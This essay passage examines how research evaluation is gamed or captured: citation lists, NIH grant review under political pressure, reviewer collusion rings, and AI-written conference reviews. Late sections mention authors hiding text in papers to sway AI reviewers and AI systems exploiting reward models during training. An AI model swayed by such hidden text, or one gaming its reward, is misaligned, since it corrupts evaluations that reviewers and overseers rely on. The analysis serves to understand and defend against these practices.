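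An exclusion can also affect the person's coauthors. Since 2025 Clarivate has not counted the highly cited papers of people it excluded in earlier years. If a field requires ten such papers and a scientist has 12, three of them written with someone Clarivate later excluded, the scientist drops to nine and loses their place on the list. The rule stops cheats from crowding out honest people, but it also penalizes some of their honest coauthors.

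About 40% of the people on the 2024 list were missing in 2025, for ordinary reasons as well as suspicious ones, so an outsider can't infer much from one missing name. Losing a place probably does the most harm where an employer pays a bonus for being listed or wants an explanation when a name disappears. Simple mix-ups happen too. Alabau-Boussouira found that the 2025 mathematics list had combined the details of two researchers with the same name, and Clarivate corrected some of those details after she wrote to it.

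### Scores that resist manipulation

One alternative to secret screening is to publish more of the data. Ioannidis's *August 2026 data-update for "Updated science-wide author databases of standardized citation indicators"* (2026) gives top-cited scientists' scores with and without self-citations, their retracted papers, and the ratio of citations to citing papers. If 50 citations come from 50 papers, the ratio is 1, but if they come from five papers, it is 10, which would be worth a closer look. A university can check these figures without asking Clarivate.

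*Where Do Your Citations Come From?* (Alam, 2026) goes further with a free tool that classifies each citation by how close the citing author is to the cited one. The tool counts citations from outside a scientist's network separately from those by coauthors, colleagues at the same institution and, by default, coauthors of coauthors. It records the reason for each classification so that the scientist can challenge it. Alam says that nobody should use the scores for hiring, promotion or funding. This is good advice, because if universities rewarded citations from strangers, the citations that sellers offer would become more valuable.

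*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) is a theoretical attempt to deal with that problem. It proposes a reputation system for an open network where anyone can publish and fake accounts are easy to create. The system measures several signals and gives each author the score of their weakest one. The idea comes from treating infections with several drugs at once, chosen so that resistance to one makes a microbe more vulnerable to another.

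For example, one signal might measure how many citations an author has and another how widely the citing authors are spread. Suppose an author has 5 points on each, then buys citations that raise the first signal by 3 points but lower the second by 2 because they all come from the same few sources. The author's score would rise from 5 to 5.5 if it were the average of the two signals, but fall from 5 to 3 if it were the minimum.

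Prost proves how far this protection goes, in a model where the effects of gaming simply add up. Suppose there is some way of weighting the signals so that no trick raises the weighted average by more than the trick costs. The minimum can never exceed a weighted average, so

net gain from gaming ≤ (weighted average of the honest signals) − (lowest honest signal)

With equal weights, an author whose honest signals are 5 and 5 gains nothing from tricks, and an author with 6 and 4 gains at most 1. The designer doesn't have to know the right weights, as long as they exist. If no such weights exist, some combination of tricks raises every signal by more than it costs, and taking the minimum won't help. A seller who could provide citations from many unrelated and respectable authors at a low price would break the system.

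Taking the minimum of the two signals can also penalize honest scientists. A scientist with signals of 9 and 3 ranks below one with 4 and 4, even if the first has done more important work in a small specialty. In Prost's simulations, taking the minimum made fake accounts, citation rings and floods of generated papers lose rank once they became large enough, but it also weakened the link between rank and quality for honest authors. The data were synthetic, and nobody has built the system yet.

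Authors in the proposed network can also stake some of their reputation on a criticism of someone else's paper, and lose it if they are wrong. In the simulations, the network rarely settled these criticisms because the evidence needed to decide who was right was seldom available.

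## American grant review and political control

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Committees of scientists score grant applications, and for decades the NIH used a nearly mechanical rule to turn those scores into funding decisions. Since 2025 the Trump administration has weakened that rule and given political appointees more influence over who gets grants.

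### From scores to grants

In the period covered by *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), the standard NIH grant, the R01, averaged $1.7 million over three to five years. Applications went to about 180 standing committees called study sections, each covering a subject such as cellular signaling. A study section had 15 to 30 "permanent" members, who served for four years, and 10 to 20 temporary ones.

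Up to three committee members read an application closely and scored it. The committee rejected the weakest third to half without discussion. It then discussed the rest, and all members scored each one anonymously. NIH averaged their scores and converted the average into a percentile, the percentage of that year's applications to the same committee that scored better. Each NIH institute funded its applications in order of percentile until it ran out of money. The worst percentile it funded was its payline.

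Suppose 30 members score an application on NIH's current scale, where 1 is best and 9 is worst. If its average is 2.4 and 12% of applications do better, it misses a payline of 10. A generous committee can't help its field by giving every application better scores, because the ranking stays the same. A single member also has limited power. Changing one vote from 2 to 9 moves the average by only 0.23, though that can be enough to change the outcome near the payline.

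Institutes made some exceptions. According to Li, they funded fewer than 4% of applications out of score order. A government audit found that 13% of the R01 grants funded from 2003 to 2007 had scores worse than the payline. These figures are compatible, because if a fifth of applications succeed, 13% of funded grants is 2.6% of all applications.

Applicants could still try to influence who judged them. They usually knew who the permanent members were. They could also suggest a study section, and they usually got their first choice. NIH destroyed the individual scores after each meeting, so nobody could check later how each reviewer had scored an application.

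### How well the scores predict results

In 2015 Danielle Li and Leila Agha checked reviewers' scores for more than 130,000 funded R01 grants against the publications and citations the grants produced. They compared grants from the same committee and year, and controlled for the applicant's publications, earlier grants and employer. A score about ten percentile points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. The reviewers therefore seem to have noticed something that wasn't in the applicant's CV.

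*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalyzed the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better. NIH funding cutoffs are seldom looser than that, so these are the applications NIH has to choose among. Within this group, the percentile explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. When a grant from the more cited half was compared with one from the less cited half, the more cited grant had the better score about 54% of the time. Of the grants with a perfect percentile of zero, 17% produced no citations.

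The two results are less contradictory than they look. Fang and colleagues also found that each percentile point worse was associated with 9.6 fewer citations on average. A ten-point difference would therefore mean 96 fewer citations, which is large compared with the median of about 128 per grant in their sample. The scores are poor predictors for any particular grant, but choosing thousands of grants by score can still produce noticeably more citations than choosing them at random. Neither study can show how the rejected applications would have done if funded.

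Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the best 20% of applications and let NIH choose among them "on a random basis or according to programmatic priorities". The second option would be much easier to corrupt, because it gives whoever interprets the priorities a lot of discretion that a lottery would remove.

Suppose a committee ranks 100 applications and there is money for 13. An official rejects three of the top 13 for political reasons and funds numbers 14, 15 and 16 instead. At 9.6 citations per point, this might reduce citations by about 18 per funded grant. Nobody could detect that difference in 13 grants, because some grants produce no citations and others produce thousands.

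### Disagreement between reviewers

Reviewers also disagree with each other. For *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues asked 43 scientists to review 25 real applications that NIH had eventually funded. The team found no agreement among the reviewers and concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, Pier explains that each reviewer was consistent, but reviewers differed in how they turned the number of weaknesses into a score.

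Discussion among reviewers doesn't necessarily make grant scores more consistent. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) describes four mock study sections that reviewed overlapping sets of applications. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement among reviewers was 0.08 before the meetings. Afterwards it was 0.67 within each panel, but −0.05 between panels. The members of each panel had persuaded each other, and a different panel would probably have settled on different scores.

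This makes favoritism harder to recognize. If one member talks the others into liking a friend's application, the final votes will look like 30 separate opinions.

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) argue in *When zero may not be zero* that Pier's result does not prove that review is arbitrary. Pier and colleagues used only successful applications, which were probably similar in quality. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications. If quality has a variance of 1 and reviewers' errors have a variance of 0.67, reliability is 0.6. With the same errors, reliability falls to 0.13 if the applications are so similar that quality has a variance of only 0.1. Erosheva and colleagues found a reliability above 0.6 in NIH data covering the full range of applications.

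Reviewers can tell strong applications from weak ones, but NIH has to choose among the strong ones, so low agreement about those still matters. In another experiment, 412 scientists judged 48 applications, half of which NIH had not funded, and agreement was again low.

Disagreement among reviewers may have no simple remedy. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, looked for explanations in 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They found some, such as less disagreement between reviewers of the same gender, but most of the effects were small.

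### Bias and knowledge

A reviewer who knows an applicant's field well may judge the application better, but may also want more money for that field. Li's study of almost 100,000 NIH applications separates the two effects. It was published as *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2017), but the figures below come from the 2013 draft unless otherwise stated.

Li counted an applicant as related to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get cited more, so a simple comparison would confuse relatedness with quality. To separate the two, Li used the fact that permanent reviewers had more influence than temporary ones but similar scientific records. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent ones.

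Li also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. Applicants for R01 grants often propose work they have nearly finished, and many publish it even if NIH turns them down. Li matched application titles to papers that the applicants published soon afterwards, too early for the grant to have affected the papers, and counted their citations.

Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, for instance from 20% to 20.6%. Improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation would have had the same effect. Part of this was bias, because related applicants did better than others of the same quality. But the connection between quality and funding was also over 50% stronger for applicants related to at least one permanent member, so weak applicants in a reviewer's own area benefited less from being related, or were even hurt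 by it.

The 3.1% is smaller than the 13% premium for connections in Italy and the 39% premium for hometown ties in China, but the tie Li studies is much weaker than having a former supervisor on the committee, and the estimate measures only the difference between a tie to a permanent reviewer and a tie to a temporary one.

### Should a tie disqualify a reviewer?

Li's model can be turned into a numerical example. Suppose the quality of applications is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the money would be worth 7 if the committee spent it elsewhere. A reviewer in the same field sees the quality exactly, but gets a private benefit B from each grant to the field. This reviewer recommends every application above 7 − B. The committee's average gain per application is then

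(9 − B²)/20

An unbiased expert produces a gain of 0.45. The gain falls to 0.40 when the bias B is 1, to 0.25 when B is 2, and to zero when B is 3. If B is higher than 3, the committee would do better to ignore the recommendation.

If a rule replaces the expert with a neutral reviewer who can only tell whether an application is above or below 5, funding everything above 5 produces a gain of 0.25. Excluding the expert therefore helps only if B is above 2. A small bias does little harm because the extra applications it lets through are nearly good enough, while a reviewer who knows little makes larger mistakes.

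Li estimates that treating related applicants as if they were unrelated would lower the quality of the research NIH funds by 2% to 3%. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the figure from the published study at about 3%. According to the published abstract, the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. So a rule against related reviewers would probably lower the quality of funded research slightly, and a funder might accept that loss if applicants trusted the results more.

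NIH bars reviewers from judging applications by close collaborators and colleagues at their own institution, and the ties Li studied are mostly those that remain after these exclusions. The study therefore doesn't justify letting people judge their friends. A supervisor has a stronger personal interest than someone who has only cited a paper, and probably doesn't have enough extra knowledge to make up for it.

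In Li's model, the reviewer has no vote and influences the committee only through advice. Letting a conflicted expert speak but not vote would therefore do nothing about biased advice unless someone else in the room knew enough to challenge it.

Citations may also miss part of the harm. Li points out that a field that looks like an old boys' club may put off minority students or students from rural institutions. Application data don't include people who never apply.

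### The August 2025 order

On August 7, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking", that gave the officials above scientific reviewers more power over grants. It requires each agency to appoint a senior official to review funding announcements and individual grants. Peer review may continue, but its recommendations are advisory, and appointees may not routinely defer to them. Grants must advance the president's policy priorities where applicable, and agencies must make it easier to end grants that no longer do.

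NIH's institutes always had the formal power to depart from the scores, but officials were expected to have a reason for funding an application out of ranked order. The executive order now requires appointees to use their own judgment on every grant.

The order amounts to capture, which need not be illegal or even undesirable. But it removes one of the usual protections of discretionary judgment, the need for an attacker to influence each committee separately. One instruction from the White House can now affect every study section's recommendations, much as one method of gaming a formula works against every university that uses it.

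### What has happened since

Agencies had begun ending grants months before the order. The Bethesda Declaration, a protest by NIH staff in June 2025, put the total at 2,100 NIH research grants worth about $9.5 billion. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other fields of basic science, had ended well over a thousand by then. Many concerned diversity, gender or misinformation. Agencies ended these grants even though they had already passed peer review.

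The courts partly protected grant recipients. In June 2025 a federal judge in Boston, William Young, ruled that NIH had ended hundreds of grants illegally. In August the Supreme Court voted five to four to let NIH withhold the money while the case continued, because the claims for payment probably belonged in a different court. A different five-justice majority left in place the ruling against the guidance behind the terminations. In a separate case in June 2025, a judge in California ordered the NSF and two other agencies to restore grants to University of California researchers. A laboratory that has to dismiss its staff during the litigation may not recover even if it wins.

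NIH's success rate for research projects also fell, from 18.5% in 2024 to 13.0% in 2025, according to the blog that published *NIH Fellowship awards for FY2025 by race*. The blog also reports that the number of fellowships for Black applicants was 66.3% of its 2023 level, compared with 90.5% for white applicants. Without the number of applications and their scores, the fellowship figures don't show why the awards changed.

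The lower success rate isn't by itself evidence of political selection either, because the White House budget office made NIH pay for more grants in full at the start, leaving less money for other grants. A five-year grant of $500,000 a year normally takes $500,000 from the first year's budget. Paid in full at the start, it takes $2.5 million, as much as the first year of five such grants paid annually.

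NIH also replaced fixed paylines with a "Unified Funding Strategy", under which institutes weigh scores together with the agency's priorities and other considerations. 27 UNIHTED (2026), a group that campaigns on behalf of NIH staff, objects in *Changing policies without staff input is creating foreseeable damage* that this makes review and funding decisions less transparent. The group also reports in *The Quiet Attack On Science* that NIH moved all peer review into one center and disbanded that center's advisory council. Centralizing review might make it more consistent, but anyone who wants to influence the choice of reviewers now has only one office to deal with.

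In August 2026 NIH proposed keeping peer-review scores secret, which raised concerns about political interference, according to SEJ's *NIH Plan To Keep Peer-Review Scores For Grants Secret Draws Concern* (2026). A rejected applicant who knows her application received a strong score, such as the 3rd percentile, can suspect that it was rejected for something other than its quality. If applicants no longer learn their scores, a political veto will look to them like an ordinary rejection.

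The administration has tried to go further. In May 2026 the budget office proposed regulations that would give political appointees the final say on research grants (Vergano, 2026, *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say on research grants*). In September The New York Times reported that the White House was drafting another order, which would create an outside committee that could veto NIH grants that didn't fit the president's agenda (quoted in Goddard, 2026, *White House Moves to Take Control of NIH Grants*). Members of Congress objected (Roll Call, 2026, *Lawmakers bristle at Trump effort for tighter control of NIH*).

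### Accountability to voters

The administration argues that grants are public money, so officials who answer to an elected president should decide how to spend it. In its 2025 order, the administration complains that agencies paid for ideological projects and unsafe research, and that complicated applications favor institutions that can afford experts to write them. It also asks agencies to spread grants beyond the usual recipients.

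Some of the evidence on peer review supports this case. Reviewers favor their own fields, they receive grants from the same system, and voters can't remove them. Their scores are a weak guide among the best applications, so an official who chose from that group for other reasons might do little damage to science. Li and Agha found that the few grants NIH had funded despite very poor scores did better than those scores would suggest. But NIH staff presumably chose those grants for their scientific promise rather than for political priorities.

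Critics argue that appointees lack the knowledge to judge research and have their own reasons to misjudge it. The director of the American Educational Research Association (AERA) called the order "an unprecedented attack on scientific peer review" (AERA, *Executive Order Targets Federal Grantmaking, Expands Political Oversight and Termination Authority*, 2025). A year later, Newhouse's *A year after sounding the alarm* (2026) reported NIH employees' warnings that political influence had become entrenched.

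Much of the disagreement depends on when politicians intervene. If Congress or the president decides in advance to spend more on diabetes, voters can see the decision, and diabetes researchers still have to compete for the money. An official who can reject individual grants after seeing the names can punish a particular university or scientist. This could plausibly happen, since the Times report describes the September draft as a way to expand the pressure on elite universities. Accountability to voters is a good argument for letting politicians set priorities in advance, but a much weaker one for letting officials reject individual grants, especially when the reasons and the scores are secret.

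### NIH's search for new indicators

While appointees were gaining discretion, NIH was also looking for better metrics. Its *Request for Information on Measuring and Rewarding Scientific Impact* (2026), issued on June 18, criticized the reliance on publication counts and citations and asked for suggestions of "specific, measurable indicators" to reward other contributions. It named replication, data sharing, mentoring, collaboration, entrepreneurship, basic research and benefits to the public, including public trust. It did not propose to award grants by formula.

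SPARC, which campaigns for open access to research, agreed that publication counts and journal impact factors should carry less weight. Its *Response to Request for Information on Measuring and Rewarding Scientific Impact* (2026) asked NIH to reward open research practices explicitly. FASEB, a federation of biological societies, was more cautious. It said new indicators should complement expert judgment and warned against rewarding whatever is easiest to count (Neely, 2026, *FASEB Responds to NIH RFI on Measuring and Rewarding Scientific Impact*).

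Scientists could also game the new indicators. They could replicate only findings that are almost certain to hold up, or split one dataset into five to increase the number they share. NIH apparently expects some unintended consequences, since it asked respondents about them.

A binding formula would have made some of the political intervention harder. If the law had required NIH to fund applications strictly in order of score, an appointee could not have quietly skipped one from a disfavored university. But whoever sets the formula's weights can still influence which applications win. Suppose a study of health inequality scores 9 for rigor and 2 for entrepreneurship, and a proposal for a medical device scores 6 and 8. If rigor counts for 80% of the total, the inequality study wins by 7.6 to 6.4. If the two criteria count equally, the device wins by 7 to 5.5. An administration that disliked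 research on inequality could change the weights to disfavor it without mentioning inequality or reading any applications.

Such a change would at least be public, and it would affect the administration's friends as well as its opponents. When the Australian government proposed dropping publication counts from its university funding formula, universities managed to keep them, partly because they could calculate what they would lose. Scientists can't organize in the same way against a veto they don't know about. But a biased formula applies to everyone at once, while appointees have to find the grants they want to stop. In 2025 agencies made finding them easier by using a crude formula, a search for keywords associated with diversity.

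A formula also protects only the decisions it covers. It could not have protected grants that agencies ended after awarding them, unless the law also limited the reasons for ending them. The protection also depends on who can change the formula. An agency head can quickly revise an internal payline policy, but changing a formula that Congress has written into law requires another vote. The need for a vote would also delay a well-intentioned fix when applicants learned to game the formula.

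## Computer science conferences, colluding reviewers and AI reviewers

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, which review full papers and can carry as much prestige as journals. At a large conference, unpaid reviewers judge thousands of papers in a few months, often while their own papers are in the same competition. Some organizers have experimented on real decisions, whereas the NIH panels that failed to agree with each other were mock panels.

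### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, received 1,678 papers in 2014. Its organizers picked 170 at random and sent each to two separate committees. In 2021 a new team repeated the experiment with a tenth of that year's 9,122 papers, without telling the committees. The figures in the table come from *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023).

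| | 2014 | 2021 | 2021, if both committees had chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 | |
| Committees disagreed | 26% | 23% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% | 77% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 18% | 15% | 23% |

The committees did better than chance, mainly because they agreed about many weak papers. But different reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

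Some of the disagreement in 2021 was over papers that could reasonably have gone either way. Treating the papers that committees marked as borderline more leniently lowers the disagreement rate from 23% to 16%. But the two committees reached opposite decisions on 24 papers even though each was unanimous. Being more selective wouldn't have helped, since the committees recommended 29 and 25 papers for special honors and only three papers were on both lists.

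Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half of the variation in the 2014 scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share. They also looked up citations seven years later. Better scores were associated with more citations among 680 rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere, but not among accepted papers. This resembles the finding that NIH scores do little to predict which of the best applications will do well.

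Cortes and Lawrence don't want to eliminate the inconsistency between committees. Two committees that accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly but choose badly, and any committee using that rule would reject a good paper with few references. Authors could also quickly game the rule by adding references.

But when honest reviewers disagree this much, a dishonest one is hard to detect. A friend of the author who praises a paper that two other reviewers dislike looks like any other dissenter. The friend's score also strongly affects the average. With three reviewers, changing one score by seven points moves the average by 2.3 points, ten times as much as on an NIH panel of 30.

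### Favors between reviewers

At many computer science conferences, reviewers "bid" for the papers they want to review, based on titles and abstracts. In 2021 the computer scientist Michael Littman described in Communications of the ACM how groups of researchers had exploited this. Members of a collusion ring tell each other which papers are theirs, conceal their connections, bid for each other's papers and write glowing reviews.

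Some colluders also bid from duplicate accounts, lobbied the senior reviewers who oversee decisions, or sent threatening emails to honest reviewers whose names they had discovered. Conferences hide authors' names from reviewers to prevent favoritism, but the colluding reviewers already knew whose papers they were reviewing.

Colluding reviewers can repay each other within the same conference because they both submit and review papers there, whereas the Italian professors who traded votes often had to wait years for the return favor. Since most conferences can accept only a limited number of papers, each paper that a ring gets accepted probably takes a place from an honest author.

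The organizers of one AI conference uncovered a collusion ring after what Littman calls "countless hours" of analysis. Littman didn't name the conference or the people, or explain how they were first detected, so outsiders can't tell how large the ring was. Littman also knew of a possible ring in computer architecture and believed the problem was growing, but two cases can't show how common collusion is.

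### Changing who reviews what

Bids were worth manipulating because they had a large effect on who got which paper. Leyton-Brown, Mausam and colleagues (2022), in *Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences*, explain how bids were used at the 2021 meeting of AAAI, a general AI conference. A program gave each reviewer an expertise score between 0 and 1 for each paper, then raised it to a power that depended on the bid. The power was 0.25 for an eager bid, 1 for no bid and 20 for an unwilling one. A reviewer with an expertise score of 0.5 who bid eagerly therefore scored 0.84, ahead of a better-qualified reviewer with 0.8 who hadn't bid.

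The organizers therefore threw out suspicious bids. They ignored all of an ordinary reviewer's bids if fewer than nine were positive, or if at least 40% of the positive ones were for one author's papers. They also examined people who declared implausibly many conflicts of interest, since declaring conflicts can steer a paper away from experts or towards a chosen reviewer. One person had listed 35 institutional email domains.

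The program also tried not to assign a paper to two reviewers who had written together or came from the same region, and to keep two people who had bid on each other's papers from reviewing them. It penalized these assignments rather than banning them, because in a small specialty the only qualified reviewers may know each other. The penalties had little effect on the quality of the matches. According to *Tradeoffs in Preventing Manipulation in Paper Bidding for Reviewer Assignment* (2022), the regional rule lowered it by 0.85%.

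AAAI could be wrong about many people without doing much harm, because applying its rules did not involve accusing anyone. An innocent reviewer whose bids the program ignored got different papers, and most papers had plenty of other qualified reviewers. By contrast, an honest scientist whom Clarivate wrongly excludes from its list loses something valuable. Several other conferences adopted all or part of AAAI's system in 2022. Nobody knows how much collusion the system prevented, because the original amount is unknown.

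Other conferences made the assignments partly random, according to *What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?* (2024). If two colluders would otherwise be sure of getting each other's papers, capping the chance of any particular match at 50% and drawing the two matches independently means that both get a friendly reviewer at most a quarter of the time. The cap may also keep a paper from its best reviewer. *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that combines such a cap with penalties like AAAI's and can assign more than 20,000 papers in under 20 minutes.

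Catching a ring afterwards is harder. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024) tested several algorithms on realistic bidding data with simulated rings added. All of them missed some rings that were larger than any honest group with similar bidding habits.

A newer method uses acceptance decisions instead of bids. Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, delete a suspected group's reviews and recalculate which papers the conference would have accepted. Suppose a conference accepts 800 papers, including ten by members of the group, and only four of those ten would have been accepted without the group's reviews. The group's influence is then 6/800, or 0.75 percentage points. The method compares this with the influence of randomly chosen groups of the same size.

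Rabinovitz and colleagues tested the method only on simulated rings, because nobody has a reliable list of real ones. The method needs an honest majority, since a ring that dominates the reviewing would set the standard for what looks normal. Like tests for citation rings, it could also flag a circle of honest specialists.

### AI-written reviews

The number of papers has since grown faster than conferences can comfortably handle. ICML, another machine learning conference, received 6,538 papers in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that AAAI received nearly 29,000 for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. Many reviewers now use AI to help them review.

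*Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) describes a November 2025 analysis of the reviews for the 2026 edition of ICLR, a third machine learning conference. The detection company Pangram classified 15,899 of the reviews, or 21%, as entirely AI-written, and found some use of AI in more than half. Pangram sells such detectors and so benefits from alarming results, but its detector classified none of the ICLR reviews it checked from 2022, before ChatGPT, as entirely AI-written.

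The AI-written reviews had a higher average score than the human ones (4.43 compared with 4.13), according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026). Emi takes this as a sign that reviewers were letting AI judge the papers as well as write the reviews, though lenient or hurried reviewers may just be more likely to use AI. However, *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) cites a study in which AI systems produced 11,000 reviews of 1,000 conference papers, and their ratings were also more positive than human ones and varied less.

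Conferences have responded with different rules:

- ICLR's 2026 edition required reviewers to disclose any use of AI and held them responsible for the result (ICLR (2025) restated this after complaints about bad reviews). For the 2027 edition, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* also makes reviewers who use AI hand in the assessment they first wrote themselves.
- ICML had two rules in 2026. Some reviewers could not use AI at all. Others could use it to understand a paper and polish their writing, but not to find strengths and weaknesses or draft the review. Authors could insist on the strict rule.
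- AAAI added one AI review, clearly labeled, to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers it sent for full review in 2026.

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that most other large computer science conferences, including NeurIPS's peers, ban AI in reviewing or allow only limited help from it.

These rules are hard to enforce. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that ICML found 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by people who had agreed not to use AI but did. ICML rejected 497 papers these reviewers had submitted. Agarwal and colleagues thought they might have caught only the most careless cases. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the strict rule admitted using AI, and 36.5% of those under the looser rule admitted at least one use that it prohibited.

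Pangram's detector classified only 52% of the reviews submitted under the strict rule as human-written. Either many people didn't admit to using AI even anonymously, or the detector overcounts AI-written reviews. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which five detectors often classified human reviews as AI-written after an AI had polished them. With tens of thousands of reviews, even a small error rate would produce hundreds of false accusations.

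ICML also assigned the two rules at random to some of its papers and reviewers. It accepted 27.0% of papers under the strict rule and 26.5% under the looser one, and average scores were almost identical. These results are reassuring about the looser rule, but they don't show that AI-written reviews are harmless, because neither rule allowed them and many people broke both.

### One reviewer at every conference

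Human reviewers differ, as the NeurIPS experiments showed, so a style that impresses one may irritate the next. A widely used AI system applies much the same preferences to every paper. If a style wins over one in five human reviewers, it will win over at least two out of three independent reviewers about 10% of the time. But if all three paste the paper into the same AI system and adopt its assessment, anything that gets a good assessment from that system will win over the whole panel, and it will probably work at the next conference too.

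Authors with access to the AI system that will review their paper can also revise the paper until the system rates it highly. They could not ask an unknown human panel for 50 opinions before the deadline. Although an AI reviewer writes judgments as a human reviewer does, an attacker can study it like a published formula. AI systems in training can exploit reward models, which imitate human raters, in a similar way.

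An AI system differs from a formula in that it may give different answers to the same question, and a conference can keep the system's instructions secret or use several systems. Organizers who discover a trick can also correct for it on every paper at once, which they couldn't do with 17,000 human reviewers, but until then the trick could work on any paper.

Some authors have hidden text in their papers to sway AI reviewers. Tools for vetting science are "surprisingly easy to fool", according to the headline of Ananya's 2026 article in Science News. Being good at finding errors doesn't seem to protect a system from manipulation. Clanuwat (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, built a system that was good at finding contradictions planted in conference papers, but it could still be manipulated.

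### How well AI judges research

AI is probably most useful for finding errors. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment in which organizers inserted a flaw into a paper and only one of 79 human reviews caught it, while GPT-4, a 2023 model, could find certain flaws.

Whole reviews are harder to compare. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews beat those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. They also cite two earlier comparisons with conflicting results. Human reviewers of 119 articles for the medical journal *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did, but two editors at a cardiology journal rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher on five of seven criteria. A thorough, well-written review can still be wrong about whether the research is worth doing.

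Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested that kind of judgment in *TASTE*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog. They gave AI models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts on 60% of the pairs, or about 55, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would match the experts on at least 55 pairs about 4% of the time. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance.

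The test is small and covers one young field, in which experts often disagree. Still, these models are much better than their predecessors at mathematics and programming, and the test found no similar improvement in choosing what to work on. If a conference let them decide, the decisions would be consistent, but there would be little evidence that they were good.

The UK Metascience Unit, a government-backed team that studies how science is run, wants to use AI differently. Its co-head, Ben Steyn, proposes a "basket of indicators" for qualities such as novelty, rigor and impact, according to Research Agenda's *The metascience unit sets out its thinking on AI-powered research evaluation* (2026). Researchers would validate each indicator separately instead of asking a chatbot for an overall assessment. Steyn thinks people should still make the value judgments about quality, and says the unit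 is gathering evidence and has not committed anyone to using the indicators.

Separate indicators would be easier to check than a chatbot's verdict. But if funders used them to allocate money, they would become formula metrics, and authors would write to score well on them. Like Burgess's parole formula, a novelty indicator tested on old papers would have been tested only on people who weren't trying to game it. It may fail once authors can ask an AI system to make their work score as novel. Somebody would also have to decide how to weight the indicators, and the unit is supporting a project with philosophers on who that should be.

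### When papers become cheap

You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, model what happens when papers arrive faster than reviewers can check them. Let q be the share of claims that reviewers have time to verify. They judge the rest by cheap signs of quality, such as benchmark scores or technical-looking prose. If r is the variance of the errors in those quick judgments divided by the variance in true quality, then

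correlation between score and quality = 1/√(1 + (1 − q)²r)

Suppose r is 4 and reviewers have just enough capacity to check every paper, so the correlation is 1. If the number of papers quadruples, roughly as ICML's did in three years, and that capacity stays the same, q falls to 0.25 and the correlation falls to 0.55. The formula assumes that every score blends both kinds of judgment. If reviewers instead fully checked a quarter of the papers and only glanced at the rest, the correlation would be 0.50.

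Authors in the model respond by putting less effort into sound work, and if checks are rare enough and polish is easy enough, they put in none. In the small model of padding, AI raises k, the payoff from padding relative to real work. You and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should verify claims, for instance by testing whether a paper's code does what the paper describes, rather than imitate human scores. That would increase q, though it wouldn't help a committee judge which correct results matter.

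Random decisions make submitting many papers even more attractive. An author with ten weak papers, each with an independent 5% chance of acceptance, has a 40% chance of getting at least one accepted. Few people would have tried this when each paper took months to write, but now an author can do it with a subscription to an AI system, without a paper mill.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027. Its program committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that it did so partly because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

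The limit is a simple formula that stops people from submitting extreme numbers of papers, but five is still a lot for one deadline. The video takes an honest author little effort and is awkward for someone who doesn't understand the proof, though they can rehearse a script. Publishing the names means authors risk their reputations if they submit nonsense. It also lets reviewers recognize their friends' papers, which conferences with anonymous submissions try to prevent.

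The rules didn't keep submissions down. The two previous editions drew about 800, and the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026. If each video lasted five minutes, watching them all once would take about 139 hours.

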